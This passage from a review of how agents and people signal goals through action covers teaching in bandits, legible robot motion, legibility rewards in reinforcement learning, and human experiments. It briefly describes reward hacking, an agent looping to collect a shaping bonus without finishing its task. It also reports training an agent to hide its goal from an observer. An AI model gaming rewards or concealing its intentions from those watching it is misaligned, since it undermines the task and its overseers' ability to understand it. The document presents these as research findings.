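Stone and Kraus prove that it is never optimal for a teacher to pull the poor arm to show how bad it is. With one round left, pulling the poor arm earns at most poor + good, which is less than the minimum of best + poor from taking the best arm. For longer games, the proof compares a teacher who pulls the poor arm with one who takes the best arm and waits for the learner's own pulls to supply the evidence.

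The teacher should also never pull the arm that the learner is about to pull. Suppose the learner is about to choose the good arm. If the teacher pulls it first, the learner makes its following choice one round sooner. If the teacher instead pulls the best arm twice, the learner pulls the good arm itself and then makes the same following choice from the same evidence. The team gains two extra pulls of the best arm and loses one round at the end, worth at most best + good, so it comes out ahead by at least best − good. For the same reason, the teacher should not teach while the learner still has an arm to try for the first time.

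*Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits* (Barrett and Stone, 2011) extends these results to games with no fixed end, in which each later round counts for less. We can read the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after each round. Barrett and Stone show that teaching can still be worthwhile, and that the teacher should still avoid the worst arm and any arm the learner is about to pull.

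The numerical example uses the same payoffs of 10, 9 and 5, with a discount of 0.05, which means the game has a 95 per cent chance of ending after each round. Teaching earns at least 16.92, while taking the best arm earns at most 16.0. The comparison is deliberately harsh on teaching, since it assumes the worst possible outcome after teaching and the best possible outcome otherwise. It can therefore show that teaching earns more only in very short games.

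Teaching was the best action in only a minority of the situations that Stone and Kraus examined. In one game with 15 rounds left, the teacher's best action was to take the best arm in 80,300 of 81,600 possible situations. These counts don't account for how likely each situation is, so they don't show how often a teacher would teach in an actual game. When payoffs followed a bell curve, Stone and Kraus had no efficient way to find the best action with more than one round left, so they tried three simple rules: never teach, teach whenever the learner's records favour the wrong arm, and teach whenever teaching would be the best action if only one round were left. Each rule beat the others in some conditions.

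### What governs the price

A signal usually becomes more valuable when the partner has more time to use it. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two agents who act at the same time. One leads, and the other always plays the best reply to the leader's previous action. They currently earn 25 a round but could earn 40. If the leader switches straight to its part of the best combination, they earn 0 in the next round and 40 in each round after that. If it goes through an intermediate action, they earn 10, then 33, then 40 a round. Over two rounds, making no change earns 50 and the gradual route earns 43. Over three rounds, making no change earns 75, the sudden switch 80 and the gradual route 83.

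More time does not always favour teaching, because the learner may also discover the better arm for itself. In one of Stone and colleagues' bandits, the arms yield 1 unit with probabilities of 0.5 (best), 0.4 (good) and 0.16 (poor). The learner has seen one success in three pulls of the good arm and two in five of the poor one. With one round left, teaching gives up 0.1 units on average and gains only 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, so the teacher should take the best arm. With two rounds left, teaching is better, with an expected total of 1.354 units against 1.32. It is worse again with three or four rounds left, and better with 5 to 16.

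Stone and colleagues explain a similar reversal when the learner only slightly prefers the poor arm. With one round left, the teacher should give up a little reward to try to change the learner's preference. With two rounds left, the teacher need not do so, because the learner's next pull of the poor arm will probably fail and correct the mistake without the teacher giving up any reward.

The partner's power to help matters in much the same way as time. The robot that makes office supplies produces far more than the human, so a small improvement in its choice can outweigh the reward the human gives up. If the robot could make only 5 of each item or 9 of one kind, the threshold would be the solution of 11(1 − θ) = 6. The human would then make one of each for 9.1 per cent of the possible values of θ, compared with 10.9 per cent in the original game. If the robot could make 500 of each or 900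 of one kind, the figure would be 11.1 per cent. It can hardly rise further, because the robot should make a single kind anyway when θ is outside the range from 4/9 to 5/9.

A partner that can do great harm may also need teaching. Stone and colleagues describe a learner with three arms, one of which loses a million units half the time but returned 0 on its only try. One bad result from the learner's favourite arm would make the dangerous arm look best. With two rounds left, the teacher does best to pull the remaining arm, which may give the learner a safer second choice.

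A signal also has to change the partner's belief enough to change what the partner does. If the robot already knew that θ was between 0.45 and 0.55, it would make 50 of each whatever the human did, and the human would have no reason to give up even 0.02 of reward. In the block game, a literal robot that initially gives shape A a probability of 0.2 changes its belief when it sees a block at the side, but not by enough to help.

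In the bandit, past experience can make the learner's belief hard to shift. If the learner has an average of 6 from one pull of the good arm, a single payoff above 8 will raise the average past 7. If it has the same average from ten pulls, the payoff must be above 17. But a longer record does not always make teaching less worthwhile. In the game with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16 and four rounds left, the teacher should teach a learner who has seen two successes in six pulls of the good arm, but not a learner who has seen one in three.

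## Planning legible actions and testing them in teams

The value of a signal depends on what the partner will do after seeing it, and in a task with many steps this often takes too much computation to work out. Many researchers therefore use a simpler measure, legibility, which is how clearly an action or movement shows the signaller's goal, and design planners that look for actions that score highly on it. In most of this work the signaller is a robot or a program, and the observer is a person or another program.

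### Scoring a movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A movement is predictable if an observer who knew the goal would have expected it. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer that goal quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read the result.

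The two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot's hand starts 5 units from a red cup, and a green cup stands directly behind the red one, 8 units from the hand. If the robot is reaching for the green cup, its shortest path is straight ahead. The shortest path to the red cup is also straight ahead, so the observer cannot tell which cup is the goal until the hand reaches the red one.

In Dragan and colleagues' model, the observer expects efficient movement. For each goal, the observer compares the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, with the cheapest path from the start:

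P(path so far | goal) = exp(−cost so far − cheapest cost from here) / exp(−cheapest cost from the start).

Bayes' rule then turns these numbers into a belief. Suppose the cost is the length of the path and both cups are equally likely at first. While the hand moves straight ahead, the fraction is 1 for both cups, so the belief stays at 0.50.

Suppose the hand instead moves to a point 4 units forward and 3 to the right, which is 5 units from the start. The green cup is now 5 units away, so the full path to it is 10 units, 2 more than the direct path. The red cup is 3.16 units away, so the full path to it is 8.16 units, 3.16 more than the direct path. The observer therefore gives the green cup a probability of e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−3.16)), or 0.76. The detour adds 2 units to the robot's path, but it lets the observer favour the green cup before the hand has passed the red one.

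This gives a belief for each moment, and a planner needs one number for the whole movement. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, use a cost proportional to

Σ αₜ × (1 − P(true goal | path up to step t)),

where αₜ is the weight on step t. Larger weights on the early steps favour movements that reveal the goal early. The observer in this model sees the path so far and has a list of possible goals but, like the literal robot in the block game, does not expect deliberate signals.

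This cost function does not limit the length of the path. If the hand swung 10 units to the right instead of 3, the belief at that point would be 0.91, but the movement would take 21.5 units instead of 8. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) prevents this with a "trust region", a limit on how far the movement may depart from what an observer would expect. In its studies with novice users, legibility increased inside the region, but outside it people became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

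### One choice between reward and clarity

The same calculation works for separate actions if the observer uses the noisily optimal rule. Suppose there are two actions and two possible goals, and the goals are equally likely at first. Action A is worth 10 under either goal. Action B is worth 9 under the true goal and 6 under the other. With β = 1, the observer reasons as follows.

| Action | Probability under the true goal | Probability under the other goal | Belief in the true goal after seeing it |
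|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Action A is equally good for both goals, but choosing it is slight evidence against the true one. Someone with the other goal would almost always choose A, because B would lose them 4 units, while someone with the true goal would choose B about a quarter of the time.

Choosing B gives up 1 unit of reward. Let V be what the team gains later if the observer is certain of the true goal, and suppose this gain is proportional to the observer's belief in that goal. The expected total is 10 + 0.43V after A and 9 + 0.94V after B. B is better if V is more than 1 / (0.94 − 0.43), or about 2 units.

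The threshold depends on how the observer uses its belief. The calculation above applies to an observer that divides its effort between the goals in proportion to their probabilities. If the observer must instead commit to one goal and picks the more likely one, A leads it to the wrong goal and B to the right one, so B is the better choice whenever V is more than 1.

If this second observer starts with a probability of 0.7 for the true goal, its belief in that goal will be 0.63 after A and 0.97 after B, so it will choose the right goal either way. B then wastes 1 unit however large V is, even though it still has the higher legibility score.

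A score based on a fixed list of goals can also mislead when an action is strange. For example, the agent might also have an action C, worth 2 under the true goal and −6 under the other. An observer who considers only these two goals would be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the true one after seeing C, because C is even worse for the other goal. C would therefore score as the most legible action, although it gives up 8 units.

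Sreedharan and colleagues add the possibility that the signaller has a goal the observer has not thought of. They model this as a signaller who is equally likely to take any action, and assume that the observer gives it a low probability at first. If that probability is 2 per cent in this example, the observer's belief in the true goal is 90 per cent after B. After C it is 2 per cent, and the observer is 98 per cent sure that the signaller has neither of the listed goals. This may be why people lost confidence when the robot exaggerated its movements too much.

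### Planning over many steps

To plan a whole sequence of such choices, the signaller has to predict how the observer's belief will change. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes the observer-aware Markov decision process, a framework that Miura and Zilberstein proposed in 2021. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for moving from one state to the next. In the observer-aware version, the signaller's reward can also depend on what it thinks the observer believes.

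The signaller predicts this belief in three steps:

1. It solves the task separately for each possible goal.
2. It works out how a noisily optimal agent with each goal would behave.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to the actions the observer has seen.

For legibility, Miura and Zilberstein penalise the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty about the true goal. In the two-action example, the reward is −0.81 for A and −0.09 for B if we use straight-line distance. This reward doesn't include the task reward, so a designer who cares about the 1 unit that B gives up has to add it separately.

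The original framework assumes that the observer sees every state and action. Lepers and colleagues extend it to an observer who sees only part of what happens. The signaller still knows everything, including what the observer has seen, so it can choose a route that passes through the observer's field of view. Their version also allows the goal to change during the task.

The signaller's best action depends on both the state and the observer's belief, as in an assistance game. Planning is slow because this belief depends on the history and can take infinitely many values.

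Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, remove the history. Their policy-legible Markov decision process scores each action in each state as

exp(β × Q(true goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(goal)),

where Q(goal) is the long-run value of the action if the signaller has that goal, and the sum runs over all the possible goals. The signaller then maximises the total of these scores. Each score depends only on the current state and action, so standard planning methods work. The corresponding observer has no memory and judges each action by itself.

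This formula resembles the noisily optimal rule, but it divides by a sum over goals instead of a sum over actions. In the two-action example, it gives 0.50 for A and 0.95 for B, close to the Bayesian beliefs of 0.43 and 0.94. The two methods can differ much more. Adding 3 units to the value of both actions under the other goal would change nobody's choices, so the Bayesian beliefs would stay the same, but the formula's scores would fall to 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B.

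A single score also does not reflect how much task reward the signal gives up. If B were worth 5 under the true goal and 2 under the other, its score would still be 0.95, but choosing it would give up 5 units instead of 1. Task reward affects the plan only through the long-run values in the formula.

Faria and colleagues compared their planner with an earlier one by Miura and colleagues that tracks the observer's belief, using mazes with 40 to 5,625 positions and a two-hour limit per problem. The new planner always finished. The belief-tracking planner failed to finish in 40 to 60 per cent of cases in most tests, and in 4 to 13 per cent when there were at most 100 positions. When they varied the number of goals, each planner did better on its own measure of legibility, but not significantly.

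They also tested whether legible actions helped a program that infers rewards. In mazes with six possible goals, they showed the program what the signaller would do in randomly chosen positions. It identified the right goal about 80 per cent of the time after five examples of legible actions or seven of the most efficient actions. After 12 examples, there was little difference between the two. There was also no significant difference when the examples formed one continuous journey, perhaps because any journey eventually reveals its destination.

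In an online study, 150 people watched videos of a simulated robot and guessed where it was going. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the robot acted legibly and 70 per cent when it acted efficiently. The average time was 15.7 seconds for legible behaviour and 18.2 seconds for efficient behaviour. These times partly reflect accuracy, because Faria and colleagues counted a wrong guess as taking the full length of the video.

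A robot can also use legible actions to show what it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) considers a robot that shares control with a user and has no goal of its own. The robot's movements reveal which user goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes reveals its confidence in that inference. A user could then notice a wrong inference and correct it.

### Adding clarity to the task reward

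Another approach keeps the task reward and adds a bonus for legibility. The designer chooses a weight, *w*, that sets how much reward the signaller should give up for a clearer action.

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, start with an agent that has already learned the value of each action. They replace that value with

Q(action) + w × log P(true policy | action, state).

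The second term is 0 if the action makes the observer certain of the truth, and becomes more negative as the observer's belief in the truth falls. In the two-action example, with natural logarithms, A's value becomes 10 − 0.85*w* and B's becomes 9 − 0.06*w*, so the signaller chooses B when *w* is more than about 1.27. The method needs no further training, and it also works for tasks without a destination, because the observer has to distinguish between policies instead of places.

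Persiani and Hellström tested it on an agent that moves through a tunnel with cells of four colours. The agent follows one of four policies, each with a different target colour. It earns 1 unit for each cell of its target colour and loses 10 if it hits an obstacle, which ends the run. Crossing cells of another colour doesn't affect its reward but may mislead the observer. The observer gives the four policies equal probability before each action, so a belief of 0.25 in the true policy means the action revealed nothing.

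| Weight *w* | Average belief in the true policy | Share of available reward collected | Runs without hitting an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

As the weight increased, the agent kept further away from other colours. Persiani and Hellström report a noticeable loss only at high weights, which is true of the reward from coloured cells. But even the smallest weight raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 1 to 5 per cent. Increasing the weight from 1 to 5 raised that share to 13 per cent and made the agent's actions only slightly clearer. The observer was a copy of the agent's model, so the test did not measure how clear the behaviour would be to anyone else.

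Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead add the bonus during training. After each action, the signaller receives

task reward + w × (D before the action − D after it),

where D measures how far the observer's belief is from the true goal. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the order in which they write its two terms, it would be infinite whenever the observer had any doubt. With the order reversed, it is minus the logarithm of the observer's belief in the true goal.

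In the two-action example, the reversed form gives D = 0.69 before the signaller acts, 0.85 after A and 0.06 after B. A therefore loses 0.16*w* and B gains 0.63*w*. B is better when *w* is more than about 1.27, the same threshold as in Persiani and Hellström's method, because both bonuses depend on the logarithm of the same belief.

An earlier method from 2023, which Liu and colleagues call information-gain legibility, uses the entropy of the observer's belief. A bonus based on entropy alone would be the same whether an action left the observer 94 per cent sure of the true goal or of the wrong one. Liu and colleagues' bonus would be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

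An agent given any added reward may collect it without finishing the task. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that earns 100 for reaching its destination and a bonus of 2 for each of two steps on the way. If it can return to the start, it can repeat those two steps and eventually collect more than 100 without arriving. They say it is hard to guarantee that Faria and colleagues' method avoids this problem.

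Their own bonus is safer because it rewards changes in belief. If the signaller walks in a circle and the observer's belief returns to where it began, the bonuses cancel out. Liu and colleagues' proof requires the observer to hold the same belief whenever the signaller is in the same state. An observer who remembers the whole route may not meet this condition, but the signaller gets no further bonus once the observer is certain.

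The table compares these objectives on the two-action example. The last two rows use a weight of 2.

| Objective | Action A | Action B | Does the objective include the 1 unit that B gives up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian belief in the true goal | 0.43 | 0.94 | No |
| Miura and Zilberstein: minus the distance from certainty | −0.81 | −0.09 | Only if the designer adds task reward |
| Faria and colleagues: policy-legible score | 0.50 | 0.95 | No |
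| Persiani and Hellström: value plus log belief | 8.30 | 8.87 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues: reward plus fall in divergence | 9.68 | 10.26 | Yes |

All five favour B here. None of them includes V, the reward that certainty is worth to the team, so the designer has to choose a weight that reflects V.

### Training without a model of the observer

These methods all require the signaller to predict what the observer will infer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent called Alice to reveal or hide her goal without any model of the observer, Bob. Alice maximises

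expected reward + w × I(action; goal | state).

The second term is the mutual information between her action and her goal, given where she is. She learns to reveal her goal if this term has a positive weight and to hide it if the weight is negative.

To calculate the information in one state, we compare how Alice acts under each goal with how she acts on average over all her goals. Suppose her goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If she always steps towards it, an observer who sees one step learns 1 bit. If she always steps up, the observer learns nothing. If she steps up half the time and towards her goal half the time, the observer learns 0.5 bits on average, because only a sideways step reveals her goal.

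During training, Alice receives a bonus or penalty at each step based on the difference between her behaviour under the current goal and her average behaviour. She also learns to reach states where she can share or hide more later. Strouse and colleagues offer a second version that measures how much her position reveals, for cases where Bob can see where she is but not what she does, such as when he can see a robot arm's position but not the forces at its joints.

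In their first experiment, Alice and Bob each had to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of the two top corners gave a reward of 1 and the other −1, and only Alice knew which was which. When trained to share this information, she moved left or right at once. When trained to hide it, she went up for as long as she could without lengthening her route, and then turned. Bob, who learned to infer the goal by watching her, took about 30 per cent longer to reach it when she was hiding it than when she was sharing it.

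When Alice was trained neither to share nor to hide, her routes were a random mixture and Bob's results fell in between, closer to those with sharing. Hiding therefore hurt Bob's results more than sharing helped them. Strouse and colleagues trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported only the best one, so a typical observer might have benefited less from her actions.

Neither strategy lost Alice any reward in this game, because the routes were equally short. A second game tested whether she would accept a loss of reward. Each player needed a key to open the correct door and could pick up only one key. Alice could take the key for that door or make a longer trip to a master key that opened both doors. Bob started closer to the doors, so he would win the race if he learned the goal early.

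When trained to hide, Alice learned to use the master key in about half of the training runs. In those runs, Bob reached the door first or tied with her much less than half the time, compared with about 100 per cent when she took the direct route. When trained to share, Alice took the direct route. These experiments therefore show that the method can train an agent to give up reward to hide a goal, but not that it can train one to give up reward to share it.

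The information term measures how much an observer could learn, not how much a particular observer will learn or use. Strouse and colleagues show that when there are two goals and Bob only has to name the right one, more information means a higher chance of success. The connection is looser when there are more goals or more complicated rewards. For instance, the most informative of the three strategies earned the least reward in the game with paperclips and staples.

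### How much teams gained

Liu and colleagues tested their bonus on teams in which a leader knows the destination and a follower has to infer it. In their example, two agents must meet at an exit. On the shortest route, the leader's first five steps fit two exits equally well, so the follower makes a detour and the pair need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut and the pair need only 16.

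The main experiment used a 10 × 16 maze with four exits. Both agents received a reward when they finished and lost a little for each move. With a weight of 0.01, agents that used a simple learning method called Q-learning scored 0.89 on average. The best standard method, in which two agents learn independently, scored 0.54. Methods designed to train teams scored between −0.22 and 0.49.

Part of this advantage may arise because Liu and colleagues' agents explicitly infer one another's goals, which could help even without a legibility bonus. Setting the bonus's weight to zero gives a fairer comparison. With Q-learning and a weight of zero, the follower identified the right exit in less than 70 per cent of games and needed almost half the game to do so. As the weight increased, it identified the exit in nearly all games, after about a quarter of the game.

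The benefit for the task itself varied with the learning method. With SARSA, one alternative, the bonus raised the team's success rate only from 15 to 20 per cent. With a neural network, it added about 10 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues increased the weight to 0.1, the follower became even better at identifying the exit, but the team did worse. They suggest the agents were spending too much effort on showing their goals and too little on reaching them.

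A second task had three agents, six landmarks and continuous movement. Only the first agent knew which landmark to reach. The second could watch the first, and the third could watch only the second, so the information had to pass from one agent to the next. The best team with the bonus scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best standard method. Another team with the bonus also scored −1.88, so the result again depended on the learning method.

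Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested their earlier planner in leader-follower pairs. The leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete a series of objectives, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's actions. The leader acted efficiently in one condition and legibly in the other. The follower always acted efficiently towards the goal it had inferred.

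Both agents first trained together to do the task well. The follower's behaviour was then fixed while the legible leader trained with it, so the leader learned to be clear to a partner that was not signalling back.

In the foraging task, six food items lay on a grid, and both agents had to be beside an item to pick it up. A wrong guess by the follower therefore delayed the team. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes, with the same starting positions in both conditions.

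Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes. On the other two, the difference was only about one step (38 instead of 39 on the 5 × 5 grid, and 54 instead of 55 on the 8 × 8 grid). The follower identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 × 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that a larger grid gives the leader more routes to choose from, and therefore more chances to find a clear one.

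They describe the follower's faster inference as significant on every grid, but for the 5 × 5 grid they print p = 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint, because their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. Either way, the gain on that grid was very small.

The setting favoured legible behaviour. Faria and colleagues built the follower to infer goals from actions, with a model of choice similar to the one used in the leader's score. The leader was also the only source of information about the order of the items. A partner who pays less attention, or who already knows the plan, would gain less from legible behaviour.

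In the second task, a pursuit, two hunters had to catch seven prey one after another, and the prey moved to stay as far from the hunters as possible. Faria and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each grid size and condition.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, efficient leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner with a legible leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
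| 10 × 10 | About 113 | About 90 | Yes |
| 15 × 15 | About 135 | About 135 | Yes |
| 20 × 20 | About 315 | About 315 | No |

On the smallest grid, the legible team caught the prey about 20 per cent faster. On the middle grid, the follower still understood the leader sooner, but the team caught the prey no faster. The leader's less direct movements seem to have offset the benefit of the better inference.

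Faria and colleagues think the extra time helped the prey, which had more room to escape or gather in groups on larger grids. The prey could benefit from this without understanding the hunters' signals. In Strouse and colleagues' game, the information itself caused the harm, because Bob could use Alice's clear behaviour to beat her to the door.

For tasks with opponents, Faria and colleagues propose that the leader switch between the two kinds of behaviour. It could signal clearly while the prey are spread out and a delay does little harm, then take the most direct route once they begin to gather.

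## How people signal through action, and how well observers read them

Most of the signallers described so far have been programs following a formula. Experiments show that people also act differently when someone else needs to learn from what they do.

### Taking a path and showing it

In Ho and colleagues' model of showing, the demonstrator chooses between whole paths. The probability of showing path *j* when the true reward function is *R* is

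P(show j | R) = B(j)^α / Σ B(j′)^α,

where B(j) is the belief in *R* that a literal observer would hold after seeing path *j*, and the sum runs over all the available paths. If α is 0, the demonstrator picks a path at random. As α grows, they choose the most convincing path more and more often.

Suppose one possible goal is diagonally ahead to the left and another is diagonally ahead to the right. A demonstrator who wants to show that the goal is on the left can step forward and then left, or left and then forward. Someone heading for the right-hand goal might easily step forward and then turn the wrong way, but would rarely start by stepping left. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities.

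| Route | Chance that someone heading left takes it | Chance that someone heading right takes it | Observer's belief in the left goal | Chance of showing it, α = 1 | Chance of showing it, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, then left | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Left, then forward | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Ho and colleagues consider a small grid with two goals, where someone who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either of two routes. They prove that someone who is showing the task to an observer will favour the less ambiguous route.

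In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. All of them knew where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who didn't know where the reward was, did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one direction of approach was more informative. People who were showing the goal used that approach in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. They did this even though any path that ended at the goal would have revealed it.

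The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but there was one. People showing that goal changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of 3 trials, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people swerved so that they could then head straight for the goal.

The second experiment had 58 participants and a more complicated reward function. People crossed a grid to reach a yellow tile that earned points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the person 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. The demonstrators knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group were told that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the demonstrator's own bonus.

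| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Number of returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the showing group took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. The model predicts such loops when extra steps carry no penalty, because each repetition gives the observer more evidence.

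The two groups won about the same number of points. Detours took time and effort but didn't reduce players' scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward people would give up to inform a partner.

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the reward values that make the observed moves most likely. The algorithm treats the demonstrator as only doing the task, but it still estimated the true values more accurately from showing than from doing, both for people's paths and for paths generated by the models. Ho and colleagues give the size of this improvement only in a graph and do not report how well human partners learned from the same paths.

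A demonstrator often has to complete the task as well as teach it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, extend the model to a demonstrator with both aims, such as a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and wants her to learn how to tie them. He plans each action for its effect on both the shoes and her beliefs.

*Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by language in a cooperative game where teacher and learner sometimes perceived things differently. These differences harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey subtle information.

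### Exaggerated movements

Psychologists use the term "sensorimotor communication" for movements that carry out a task and also inform a partner. Vesper and Sevdalis describe an experiment in which pairs of people tried to reach their targets at the same moment. When they could see each other, they made larger movements and were better synchronised. This meets the test for deliberate signalling, because people moved differently when a partner could see them. In another study, pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher when researchers limited how well they could hear each other.

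Observers don't always agree on what an exaggerated movement means. Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals*, ran three online experiments with 50 people each. Participants saw a box move to the middle of the screen, then guessed whether it went on to a near or a far target, both hidden from view. The researchers had created the movements themselves, but told participants that an earlier participant had moved the box in a way meant to help others guess. They gave no feedback.

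When people reach for things naturally, they move faster towards distant targets. Participants who saw the box slide tended to use this relationship, choosing the far target after a fast movement. Other participants saw the box disappear and then reappear in the middle, so they knew only how long the movement took. With the most exaggerated movements, 10 of these people matched short times with the far target and 13 matched them with the near one. One of the 13 said a movement that "took longer was supposed to indicate a longer journey".

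Most people in both groups were fairly consistent. Dockendorff and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 12, and people who saw the slide averaged 5.2, while those who saw only its duration averaged 4.2. Someone guessing at random would average about 2.7, rather than 0 as the paper says, because the score ignores the direction of the difference. Both groups did better than that. People who saw only the duration noticed the signal and responded to it, but they disagreed about what it meant.

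In the second experiment, the box slid to the middle and then jumped to the hidden target. Even without a second slide to imagine, 19 of 25 people linked fast movements with the far target. In the third experiment, the box first slid away from the targets. People then clearly preferred to link fast movements with the far target only if they expected the box to slide back rather than jump. How easily people interpret the same movement can therefore depend on what they expect to happen next.

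### Whether effort earns trust

A signal may also change how the observer feels about the signaller. In *Sensorimotor communication fosters trust and generosity*, McEllin and Michael (2022) asked whether people treat a partner better if that partner makes an effort to be clear. Participants had to choose which of two targets was correct as quickly as possible. They watched a partner, who knew the answer, drag a marker towards the correct target. Some partners curved towards it early, while others moved straight ahead and turned only near the end.

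Participants believed their partners were people, but the partners were programs. After four trials with each partner, participants played a game for points with that partner. In the first experiment, they could donate some of their 10 points. In the second and third, they could invest points, which the experimenter tripled before the partner decided how many to return.

Some of the early curves were useful, and others were redundant because the participant already knew the correct target. The partner supposedly didn't know this, so the redundant signals still looked like attempts to help. The table compares each kind of signal with no signal. Each figure is the average increase in points given, divided by the standard deviation of that increase across participants.

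| Experiment (72 people in each) | Useful signal | Redundant signal |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Investment | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Investment, with 90% of the bonus depending on it | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Participants donated more after useful signals than after redundant ones, but invested about the same after both. McEllin and Michael suggest that people donate partly to repay help, whereas they invest according to how trustworthy the partner seems. A partner who tries to help may seem trustworthy even if the help turns out to be unnecessary.

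A fourth experiment, with 64 people, tested whether the partner's intention mattered. For half of the participants, the partner curved early only to avoid an obstacle. The movement was just as informative, and these participants still invested more than they did with partners who gave no early signal. But the increase was about three times as large when the partner seemed to have chosen the curve freely (0.54 against 0.18 on McEllin and Michael's standardised scale).

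These results suggest that signalling can earn trust, which the signaller in an assistance game does not need because both players already want the same reward. When people's interests differ, an effort to be clear may help the signaller later, even if the observer learns nothing from it.

The comparison may exaggerate this benefit. McEllin and Michael designed the straight movement to look inconsiderate, so participants may have been penalising unhelpful partners as well as rewarding helpful ones. Because the partners were programs, the experiments cannot show whether people who signal clearly are more trustworthy.

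### Making an action recognisable as a signal

The participants in these studies knew that their partner might be trying to tell them something. Observers often have to work out first whether someone is signalling, and a robot that wrongly assumes people are teaching it may misread them. In *I Know You Know I’m Signaling*, Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues studied how people make it clear that they are signalling.

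Participants moved a robot's arm over buttons to fly a spaceship, earning a point for each button. An alarm warned them of aliens twelve times in five minutes. They had to alert a partner who could see the arm but could not see the buttons or hear the alarm. The partner was imaginary, so participants never found out whether their signals worked.

In the first experiment, with 78 people, all the buttons were in the top half of the screen, and participants believed the partner knew this. During the ten-second periods that began with an alarm, they spent about 2.2 seconds longer in the bottom half than during other periods. About 69 per cent of signals took place entirely in the bottom half, where the arm had no other reason to go. Most of these also included repeated movements, such as small circles.

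In the second experiment, with 77 people, the buttons covered the whole screen, so no area was free of other goals. Participants made about 9.6 more repeated movements in periods with an alarm than in periods without one. In both experiments, participants chose movements that would make little sense as attempts to press buttons.

These signals took time away from earning points. At 2.2 seconds each, 12 signals would use about 26 seconds, or 9 per cent of the game. But the final score was the number of points multiplied by the number of alarms the partner responded to correctly, so a participant who never alerted the partner could expect to score nothing. The experiments show that people will signal when it is clearly worthwhile, but not how they behave when the decision is close.

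Observers seem to look for the same features. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people a moving dot that represented a person walking. Participants judged how likely the person was to be trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The more a path deviated from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). Paths with more repetitions also received higher ratings.

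Ratings also depended on context. When the researchers added barriers that explained an odd path, its average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7. In a separate test, people easily thought of ordinary reasons for even the strangest paths, so they weren't calling a movement communicative just because they could find no other explanation.

A change of desk layout doesn't have these features. People trying out layouts change them from time to time, so the robot would probably interpret the change as an ordinary choice. This does no harm if the person follows win-stay-lose-shift, because the robot can decode the switch without knowing whether the person meant it as a signal.

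### How often people stay and switch

Win-stay-lose-shift works as a code only if people follow it fairly reliably. *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour* measured how 851 people responded to rewards and losses. On average, they repeated their choice after 54 per cent of rewards and 56 per cent of losses, whereas the rule predicts more repetition after rewards.

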